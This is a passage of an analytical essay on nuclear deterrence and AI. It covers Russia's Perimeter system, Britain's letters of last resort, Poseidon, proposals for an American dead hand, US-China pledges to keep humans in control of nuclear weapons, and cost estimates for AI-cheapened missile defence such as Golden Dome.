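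Some of Perimeter's builders thought it made war less likely. Thompson (2009), a journalist who interviewed Yarynich, explains that leaders who received an ambiguous warning could switch the system on and wait, then switch it off if the warning turned out to be false, for example because the radar had picked up geese. Confirming nuclear explosions at home is much easier than confirming missile launches thousands of kilometres away. Another of his sources, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads" in Moscow.

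A leader who trusts Perimeter has less reason to launch on warning, so automating part of the retaliation could prevent a hasty human decision to launch before any warheads land. Russia has still kept the option of launching on warning. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russian silo and submarine missiles stay ready to launch within minutes. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists reliable data on an incoming ballistic missile attack among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. It also lists an attack on infrastructure that would disrupt a nuclear response, so Russia still has the fear that led to Perimeter, that an attack could stop it from retaliating.

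Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, said that Perimeter works and that Russia has improved it, but that it can launch only the missiles that survive a first strike, which may be few (Russian Defense Policy). Automation solves the problem of sending the launch order but does not protect the missiles, so a state that relies on it still needs mobile launchers, strong silos or submarines.

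In 2011 a serving commander of the missile forces said that Perimeter was on "combat duty", according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. It is less clear how much Russia depends on it. Podvig has called it "just another cog in the machine". Russia has also spent money on protecting its leaders' ability to give orders themselves. In 2020 Putin discussed a new nuclear command post able to withstand an attack (The Moscow Times, 2020).

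### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain addresses the same fear with handwritten letters. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters, one for each missile submarine, and each crew locks its letter in a safe. The navy destroys the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office. A commander who loses contact with London must complete a series of checks before opening the letter, reportedly including whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The letter may tell the commander to retaliate, hold fire, join an allied navy or use their own judgement.

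In both Britain's letters of last resort and Perimeter, a political leader acts in advance, somebody checks whether the government still exists, and a small group far from the capital carries out the retaliation. But a British commander can take days over those checks. The letter also allows for Britain not to retaliate, whereas Perimeter is meant to ensure that Russia does.

Britain can take its time to retaliate because it always has a submarine hidden at sea. The Soviet Union, by contrast, kept most of its warheads on land and most of its missile submarines in port. A silo that survived the first wave of an attack might not survive the second, so the launch order had to reach the missile fields quickly. Decapitation is still a danger for a state with a well-hidden force, but people have enough time to deal with it without automating retaliation.

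Britain's letters of last resort cost little, but they require a government that does not fear its own officers, because crews can fire without a code from London. Soviet leaders would have hated that, and Xi probably would too.

### Poseidon

Perimeter was a response to the threat of decapitation, a strike on the leadership. Russia designed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, to avoid American missile defences by travelling underwater. The torpedo is supposed to cross an ocean and explode near a coastal city or port. Reuters' *Putin says Russia tested Poseidon nuclear-capable super torpedo* (2025) calls it autonomous but says few details are confirmed. Its yield is rumoured to be several megatons.

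Kristensen and colleagues list a slow series of tests, starting with underwater trials in December 2018. Russia apparently abandoned a test in November 2022, then reportedly ejected a dummy torpedo from a submarine in January 2023 and may have held another test that June. According to Putin, quoted in TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025), a submarine launched a Poseidon on 28 October 2025 and the torpedo started its reactor for the first time. Janes' *Russia launches submarine Khabarovsk made for robotic systems* (2025) reports only a successful separation trial. Neither account shows that Poseidon can cross an ocean. In March 2026 Poseidon was still not thought to be operational, and the navy is due to receive it in 2027.

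Poseidon also needs special submarines. The *Belgorod* joined the navy in 2022, the shipyard launched the *Khabarovsk* in November 2025, and a third, the *Orenburg*, should follow by 2027. The first two can reportedly carry six torpedoes each. If the third also carries six, the three submarines could carry 18, equal to about 1 per cent of the 1,796 strategic warheads Russia already deploys.

Those 18 would add little to Russian retaliation. Russia deploys about 704 warheads on its ordinary missile submarines. If only a third of them survived a first strike and interceptors stopped four in five of those, about 47 would still land. Existing American defences could not stop anywhere near that share of so many warheads. Poseidon makes more sense as insurance against much better defences in the future, or as a way to frighten people.

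A weapon like this has to be autonomous because radio signals hardly penetrate deep water, and a journey of 4,000 nautical miles at 70 knots would take more than two days. People would decide to launch the torpedo, but its software would have to steer it and avoid pursuers. A ballistic missile also flies without human control, but only for about half an hour. A war might end during the torpedo's journey, and the government that launched it might have no way to call it back.

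Whether this counts as delegation depends on what the software is allowed to do, which outsiders don't know. If it only follows a route to a target that people chose, then people made the decision to use a nuclear weapon. If it may pick another port, or detonate the weapon early when a pursuer gets too close, the software makes part of that decision.

Poseidon is an autonomous countermeasure, so a state does not always have to choose between countermeasures and AI. But Russia didn't need autonomy to get through missile defences, because it had decoys and manoeuvring warheads, both of which it has kept.

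### An American dead hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who taught courses on nuclear command for the US Air Force, suggested that the United States might need an automated system of its own. *America Needs a Dead Hand*, their article on Air University's website, argues that new weapons are leaving presidents too little time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and a stealthy one with no useful warning. In such a system, the president would therefore choose responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces.

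The proposed American system would go well beyond Perimeter, as its proponents acknowledge. Perimeter waits until nuclear weapons have exploded and the leaders have stopped answering, whereas the American system would act on its own assessment of an incoming attack.

The best-known advocates of automated retaliation presented it as one of four options. The first was a force that could absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate, with land-based missiles on roads and railways, so even they accepted that mobile launchers might work. They objected that this option would require radical changes to a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years, and would mean accepting many American deaths in the first strike. The second objection is weak because firing back sooner does not stop warheads that are already in the air, though it might prevent some later ones.

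*Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) compared the idea to the Soviet system. The most detailed reply, *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), denied that warning times had shrunk much. Over long distances, hypersonic gliders are slower than ordinary ballistic missiles. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. Poseidon cannot reach a bomber base in Nebraska or sink submarines at sea.

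O'Brien also doubted that a machine could cope with the information it would get in a war. A program playing Go can always see the whole board, but in a war an enemy would feed the machine false data and destroy some of its sensors. AI has become far better at handling ambiguous information since 2019, which weakens part of this objection. The rest still holds, because no program can get data from a destroyed sensor, and nobody has records of a real nuclear attack to test a program on.

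His alternatives were mobile command posts, backup communications, letters of last resort for American submarines, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. All would cost far less than rebuilding the command network around AI and would leave the decision with a person.

Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, answered that critics demand perfection from machines but not from people, and that the limits of AI in 2019 would not last. He was right about the second point. Lowther, who wanted the United States to move first, also predicted that competition with Russia and China might force it to adopt technologies that its leaders had confidently ruled out. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes the same mechanism.

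*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) adds safeguards to the earlier plan. Each president would study a set of attack scenarios in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would only speed up the warning and remind the president of that choice. In a crisis, the president could switch it to automatic and tell the enemy so. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree at each step, and a person would intervene if they did not.

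Agreement between algorithms, like agreement between satellites and radars, is strong evidence only if their errors are unrelated. Programs trained on the same data could share a flaw and all be wrong at once.

Lowther and McGiffin say their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority because the president has already decided. That is true in manual mode, but in automatic mode the machine decides whether an attack is happening and which scenario it most resembles, and then authorises the launch. A prime minister who writes a letter of last resort also decides in advance, but a person still has to establish that the country has been destroyed.

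Automatic retaliation might also appeal to a state that does not fear a first strike. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a government could use it for aggression, for example by seizing territory and announcing that any attempt to retake it would trigger a nuclear response that nobody could stop. Making the state's nuclear weapons more survivable would not remove that motive.

### Promises to keep people in control

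Several governments have since promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, in terms that differ more than they seem to at first.

| Date | Who | What people must control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons | How much of the informing software may do |
| October 2024 | The Biden administration | The same, for a president's decision to start or stop using them | A later president can change the policy |
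| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning systems and conventional weapons |
| December 2024 | US Congress | Carrying out a president's decision, which requires "positive human actions" | It states a policy and sets no penalty |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Major military operations | What counts as human involvement |

The 2022 commitment appeared in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States repeated it in its nuclear policy review that year, and Britain separately promised to maintain "human political control" of its weapons at all times. The word "informing" makes the 2022 commitment the broadest of the nuclear promises, because it covers warning systems as well as the launch order. But it does not rule out automated analysis, because a government could argue that an officer who passes on a program's conclusion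 has kept the process under human control.

GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* mentions the American policy of October 2024. A month later, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House (Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024)). China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks for months, so even one sentence of agreement was an achievement, though neither side gave up much. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that nobody had feared an imminent handover to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

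An American dead hand in automatic mode would probably conflict with the law Congress passed that December, since nobody would act between the attack and the launch. Supporters of such a system could reply that the president acted by switching it on.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). CBS News reported that they also agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026).

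If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding is broader than the Lima statement because it also covers conventional operations. But it is vaguer, since he did not mention nuclear weapons and a human can be "involved" without being able to stop anything. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A binding treaty looks unlikely for now because Trump rejected global regulation of AI that same week (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

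Russia joined none of these commitments, although it is the one country known to have built such a system. Its doctrine leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. Kristensen and colleagues report that Putin's order also needs the signature of the defence minister or the chief of the general staff. Perimeter is meant for use after the leaders are dead, when these rules no longer apply. Russia could probably sign any of the promises in the table without dismantling Perimeter, by pointing to the officers in the bunker.

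None of the promises includes inspections, and it is hard to see how inspections would work. Satellite images can show how many silos a state has, but not whether a launch needs an officer's approval, and an engineer could remove that requirement by changing the software.

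## A large AI lead that makes attack cheaper than defence

In most of the cases so far, a threatened state could afford some response because the weapons that threatened it were expensive too. In Pimpale's scenario, weapons become much cheaper for one state. The scenario is set between 2032 and 2038, when AI can do almost all routine office work and most programming, and either the United States or China has a large lead in AI. The leading state uses AI to design military hardware and manage its production, which cuts its costs by about a factor of ten, while the lagging state's costs stay the same.

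Pimpale lists six obstacles to a disarming strike: launch on warning, submarines, mobile launchers, silos, the missiles that survive, and the reluctance of governments to use nuclear weapons. He argues that the expense of overcoming all six at once, rather than any law of physics, has protected nuclear forces. With cheap engineering, the leading state could build satellites and underwater drones to find the weapons, and interceptors to stop any missiles that survived. It could also make its own missiles accurate to within a few metres and give them much smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that an attack might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would make it easier for a government to contemplate.

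Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible, because missile trucks are then in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, and he thinks a government needs at least fifteen to assess a warning and order a launch. But a state cannot secretly put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit, and a rival that saw them launched would be foolish to leave its trucks in their garrisons. Pimpale accepts that missile defence suits a public buildup better than a secret one. In a public buildup, the leading state might never attack, but would show that it could and expect its rival to give way.

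### How far the price has to fall

In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the retaliating state has a ten-to-one cost advantage. He predicts a tenfold fall in the interceptor's price, which would only make the two sides even. The price would have to fall a hundredfold, to $100,000, to put the retaliating state at a ten-to-one disadvantage.

The example also assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. Pimpale gives today's American ground-based interceptors a 55 per cent chance of stopping a warhead. If their failures are unrelated, four shots raise that chance to 96 per cent. A missile may also carry several warheads.

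| What changes | Cost of the missile | Cost of stopping it | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 million | $10 million | Lagging state, 10 to 1 |
| Interceptors become 10 times cheaper | $1 million | $1 million | Neither |
| Interceptors become 100 times cheaper | $1 million | $100,000 | Leading state, 10 to 1 |
| The same, with four shots at each of three warheads | $1 million | $1.2 million | Lagging state, slightly |
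| Interceptors become 100 times cheaper and missiles 10 times cheaper | $100,000 | $100,000 | Neither |

The last row accounts for the lagging state's own use of AI, which Pimpale leaves out of the example. He puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and allows three to five years to build the missile defences. If China stayed seven months behind, it would match the AI the leading state had at the start of construction long before the interceptors were finished. The scenario therefore needs a lead of several years. Pimpale thinks one could develop, because AI will speed up AI development and governments may stop secrets from leaking between laboratories.

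Russia is closer to the position he describes. He expects Russia to depend on freely available foreign models several years behind the best. Even those models might be able to design a convincing dummy truck.

### How much of a rocket's cost is office work

Pimpale's evidence for the fall in costs comes mainly from the financial accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 per cent on administration and sales. Most of the spending in both categories pays for engineers, lawyers and managers, whose work AI might do. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is the direct cost of building and launching rockets, which includes office work as well as welding, assembly and materials.

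If AI made all the research and administration free, the company that spends 51 per cent on production would cut its costs by about half, and the one that spends 31 per cent by about two-thirds. To reach a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to eliminate 80 per cent of production costs at the first company and 68 per cent at the second.

Pimpale answers that the parts these companies buy also contain a great deal of office work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its camera, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand. The rest is mostly research and testing, spread over a small number of units. This is a good example, but an order for 100,000 star trackers would spread those costs thinly even if AI did none of the work. Research is also a much larger share of spending at a company that flies a few rockets a year than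 it would be in a factory making 100,000 identical interceptors. Most of that factory's costs would be materials and physical work, where AI saves least. (Pimpale's forecast doesn't assume better robots, so progress there would help his case.)

He also cites a 2021 study by the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues, in which aerospace manufacturing ranks in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. The score gives some indication of how much of the work AI could affect, but little indication of how far prices would fall.

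Testing limits the savings too. AI may produce a new design in an afternoon, but engineers still have to fire the motor, vibration-test the electronics and try to hit a target in space. Pimpale acknowledges that better AI eventually stops helping because engineers are waiting for experiments. He is least sure about mass production, which depends on knowledge that experienced workers have never written down. He was probably too cautious about software, though. He expected AI to complete multi-day tasks in the early 2030s, but models already often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

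### 100,000 interceptors for $20 billion

A space-based interceptor waits in orbit and rams a missile while the missile's engine is still burning, before it can release warheads or decoys. The engine burns for three to five minutes after launch, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). Most interceptors are over the wrong part of the world at any moment, so a defender needs hundreds or thousands in orbit for each missile it wants to stop.

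Pimpale thinks the leading state could put 100,000 of them in orbit for about $20 billion. He assumes that each weighs a tonne and costs $100,000 to build, and that launches cost $100 a kilogram, so building and launching them would cost $10 billion each. Launches now cost about $1,600 a kilogram, so at today's prices the launches alone would cost $160 billion. Most of the saving he expects would come from SpaceX's reusable Starship rocket, which does not depend on a lead in AI.

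Pimpale's price for the interceptor itself is admittedly a guess. He starts from a 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan for similar weapons that the government cancelled in 1993. That estimate is about $0.9 million to $1.5 million per interceptor in today's money, which he reduces by roughly nine-tenths to account for mass production and AI.

Launching 100,000 tonnes would take 1,000 flights by a rocket that carried 100 tonnes, or nearly one a day for three years. Factories would have to make about 90 interceptors a day. Drag from the thin upper atmosphere can bring interceptors down within about five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so to keep its shield, the leading state would have to go on building and launching them at more than half these rates indefinitely.

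### Golden Dome as a test of the ratio

The United States is already trying to build something like this. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, that includes space-based interceptors. Its price gives a rough measure of the cost-exchange ratio before AI cuts costs as Pimpale expects.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system meeting Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. About 60 per cent of that, or $720 billion, is for a constellation of 7,800 space-based interceptors, which could engage only ten missiles launched at almost the same time.

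If each interceptor needs replacing every five years, the $720 billion buys 31,200 of them, at about $23 million each including development, launch and operation. Pimpale estimates $200,000 each, less than a hundredth of that. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a study by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that priced a constellation of up to 85,400 interceptors at as much as $6 trillion, which is even further from Pimpale's estimate per interceptor.

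The table shows what the leading state would pay to defend against one more missile for 20 years. It uses three figures for how many interceptors must be in orbit for each missile. CBO's figures imply 780. Wilkins reports the American Physical Society's estimate of at least 1,600 for a modern solid-fuel missile. Pimpale uses 10,000 as an illustration for missiles fired from a single location.

| Cost of each interceptor in orbit | 780 per missile | 1,600 per missile | 10,000 per missile |
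|---|---|---|---|
| $23 million (implied by CBO) | $72 billion | $150 billion | $920 billion |
| $2.3 million (10 times cheaper) | $7 billion | $15 billion | $92 billion |
| $200,000 (Pimpale) | $0.6 billion | $1.3 billion | $8 billion |

The lagging state has to buy more than one missile to get one more into the air, because the first strike destroys most of them on the ground. Suppose a mobile launcher and its missile cost $50 million, the state keeps one launcher in six on the move, and half of those escape. It then has to buy 12 launchers, for $600 million, to add one surviving missile. At CBO's prices, the leading state would have to spend at least 120 times as much to stop that missile, or 12 times as much if prices fell tenfold. The two sides would spend the same amount only at Pimpale's price and with the lowest estimate of the number of interceptors.

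These figures are somewhat unfair to the leading state, because they assume that the missiles take off together from one region. Scattered truck crews who have lost contact with headquarters might not manage that. Pimpale estimates that even a submarine needs about a minute between launches, and new interceptors move into range in that time. But the table leaves out what the leading state spends on finding and destroying the other launchers. The lagging state could also halve the cost of each additional survivor by sending out one launcher in three.

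A submarine is a worse problem for the interceptors. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, note that a single Russian submarine could fire 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads. By Pimpale's rule of 10,000 interceptors per missile, a constellation of 100,000 would stop only ten of the 16 missiles, which is why he says the leading state may need several hundred thousand.

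### What Golden Dome has become

Golden Dome's managers dispute CBO's estimate. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, says it will cost $185 billion over ten years and that outsiders do not understand the design. But the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on the design, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Tom Karako, a missile defence specialist at CSIS, points out that CBO had to assume the number and type of interceptors the system would use.

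The two estimates partly cover different things. In September 2026 Guetlein said the programme's first priority was defending against an attack by a small nuclear state or a strike aimed at American leaders. He plans to finish that stage by 2028, mostly by connecting existing systems, and to add newer technologies by 2035. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* quotes CBO's judgement that even the $1.2 trillion version could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

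The space-based interceptors are still at an early stage. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests, and flight tests start in 2027. Defense One (2026) reports that Guetlein has told Congress he will not put the interceptors into production if they are unaffordable. Without them, CBO's cost estimate falls to $448 billion. *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) suggests that cheaper rockets alone would not solve the cost problem.

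The programme may also run out of money or political support. In August Guetlein warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress prioritised funding it (Novelly (2026), in *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). The next month the Senate majority leader indicated that Trump was unlikely to get the extra $18 billion he wanted for 2027. By November a former Pentagon official doubted that the programme would outlast Trump's presidency (Waterman (2026), in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*).

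The ratio currently favours the retaliating state by a very wide margin. This shows how far costs would have to fall, though it doesn't refute Pimpale, who is writing about the 2030s.

### Cheaper interceptors on the ground

Pimpale's case is stronger for ground-based interceptors than for space-based ones, which spend most of their time over the wrong part of the world. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors, which cost about $70 million each. He thinks AI could cut the price to about $3 million and let each one carry tens of small kill vehicles, which steer themselves into warheads in space. He considers it highly likely that such a force could stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each.

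Four shots at each of those 320 warheads would take 1,280 kill vehicles. With ten on each interceptor, the leading state would need 128 interceptors. At his price, these would cost under $400 million, which is cheap enough to worry any rival.

Decoys increase the number of interceptors needed, because missiles release them in space before these interceptors can reach the missiles. With nine convincing decoys for each warhead, the leading state would need 1,280 interceptors, which would cost about $3.8 billion. Pimpale proposes using lasers to tell decoys from warheads. A pulse vaporises a little of an object's surface, and the recoil pushes a light decoy off course but hardly moves a heavy warhead. This might work, but the lagging state could respond with heavier decoys, though its missiles could then carry fewer of them.

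AI would also do little to make concrete silos cheaper. An interceptor silo now costs about $21 million, so 1,280 of them would cost about $27 billion, seven times as much as the interceptors inside. Pimpale suggests putting several interceptors at each site to spread the cost.

### More warheads on existing missiles

Some states can expand their forces most quickly by putting more warheads on missiles they already have. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, under its own counting rules. Both countries have warheads in storage and missiles with room for more, so either could now expand without building new silos or other launchers.

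A submarine with 16 missiles that carry four warheads each but have room for eight could increase its load from 64 warheads to 128. To take four shots at each extra warhead, the other side would need 256 more of today's interceptors, which carry one kill vehicle each and would cost about $18 billion in total. If each interceptor carried ten kill vehicles, 26 would be enough, and at Pimpale's future prices they would cost less than $80 million. Adding warheads is therefore an excellent response to today's defences but a much weaker one to those he predicts.

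They don't help against space-based interceptors, which destroy a missile while all its warheads are still on board. They also do little to protect a missile in a silo, which is still a single target, as the MX was.

Russia could load spare warheads onto its missiles much more easily than China could. China was never subject to New START, its desert silos are for missiles that probably carry one warhead each, and its stockpile is much smaller. The leading state could also load its own spare warheads just as quickly and aim them at the other side's silos.

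### Certainty, rehearsal and visible construction

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that even a large AI lead would make a disarming strike attractive. A threatened state can use low-tech countermeasures such as road netting and dummy launchers. It can also corrupt the data that the leading state uses to train its interceptors, for example by staging misleading missile tests that it knows the other side is watching. If missile defence became perfect, the threatened state could smuggle weapons into the leading state or send them underwater, as Russia hopes to do with Poseidon.

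Pimpale responds that the state with better AI can defeat each new countermeasure faster than its rival can invent another. That is probably true of decoys, which have to fool the other side's software, but it is less true of tunnels.

The attacker would find it harder to achieve the near certainty it needs. Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. To act on this, the president would have to believe that no deception had fooled the system. The military also could not rehearse the whole attack. Even testing malware on a rival's real command network might look like the start of an attack. The attacker would have to practise on a model of the network, which would contain any mistakes the attacker's intelligence agencies had made. Better AI would allow more simulations, but all of them could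 share the same mistake.

This argument is weaker if the leading state never intends to attack. A lagging government might give in to the threat of an attack that it thought had only a 70 per cent chance of succeeding. But it would also know that the leading state might not dare to carry out the threat.

Winter-Levy also argues that rivals would notice large construction projects. Missile defences and networks of ocean sensors take years to build, and other states can respond while the work is under way.

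He makes one important exception because AI could suddenly improve the analysis of satellite images, intercepted signals and other data that a state already collects. A rival would see no new satellites or ships, so it might not know that its launchers had become easier to find. The Soviet Union similarly didn't know for years that American microphones were tracking its submarines.

Some precautions would work even if the defender did not notice that the enemy's software had improved. These include routinely using netting, avoiding the radio, varying routes and keeping some trucks on patrol. The states most at risk are those that save money by dispersing their forces only after a warning.

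### Which side moves faster

Winter-Levy suggests comparing how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage with how quickly the threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes faster, there is a period in which an attack might succeed. He and Lalwani think governments should take the possibility of very rapid AI progress seriously, even if they consider it unlikely.

Pimpale estimates that the leading state would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. A threatened state could send out its trucks within days, and could probably load stored warheads onto the first submarines within months. Netting and decoys might take a year or two. China has recently added about 47 warheads a year, so it could add roughly 140 to 235 in the three to five years that the missile defences would take. New submarines would come too late. A state that reacted promptly to a visible buildup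 could therefore do much before it was complete, but against an improvement in analysis that it could not see, it would have only the precautions it had already taken.

Bureaucracy slows both sides. The Soviet Union took 11 years to send longer-range missiles to sea after the first long-distance detection of one of its submarines. But the leading state's military would also have to test its new systems, train people to use them and coordinate an enormous operation. Winter-Levy expects these steps to take much longer than the technical breakthrough.

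*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also argues that uncertainty would hold off an attack, but only temporarily. China has its own AI industry, so it could use the delay to invest in a more secure force. That would delay an attack further, and China could keep repeating the process until AI progress slowed. The essay expects Russia to fall so far behind economically that its weapons eventually fail to protect it. Smaller nuclear powers would be in more immediate danger, because they have fewer warheads and depend more on other countries.

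The essay is persuasive about small arsenals but less so about Russia. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet they have little power to make it do things it strongly opposes. The essay uses the collapse of the Soviet Union as a precedent, but Russia kept its nuclear weapons through that collapse. A poor country can remain dangerous for a long time, though it may not be able to keep replacing countermeasures that have stopped working.

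### The kind of AI a lagging state would need

Pimpale also considers responses other than building more weapons. A lagging state could try to slow its rival's AI development, for example by cutting off its supply of chips or corrupting its training data. It could also seek a treaty. To guarantee its promises, the leading state might deposit older missile designs, or even an AI model, which its rival would receive if the leading state cheated. Pimpale thinks these measures work best before the lead has grown too large. He expects a bigger arsenal to help in the short term but to become unaffordable as the leading state's costs keep falling.

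If he is right about the longer term, cheap countermeasures will eventually fail and the lagging state will need AI, mainly in its factories and laboratories, to make missiles, launchers and decoys cheaply enough to restore the ratio. It could also use AI to search satellite pictures of its own territory for anything that reveals its trucks, and to find weaknesses in its command network before an enemy does. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten such networks. None of these uses requires delegation, and delegation would not make the missiles cheaper.

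In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider more dangerous responses to AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A threatened government might let more people order a launch. It might also build a system that fires automatically unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals, which would fully delegate the launch decision to a machine.

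Pimpale's scenario does give governments a reason to want such a system. Space-based interceptors are weakest against many missiles launched together from one place, and a field of silos could launch that way if the order came before the enemy's warheads landed. At 1,600 interceptors per missile, stopping 100 missiles launched together would require 160,000 interceptors in orbit. With ten minutes or less to react, a government might doubt that people could give the order in time.

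A state with good industrial AI could reduce that pressure by buying more trucks, submarines and decoys, so that it could wait before deciding whether to launch. A state without such AI would find automatic launch more tempting, and could build a system for it without advanced AI, since Soviet engineers automated most of a launch with 1970s technology.
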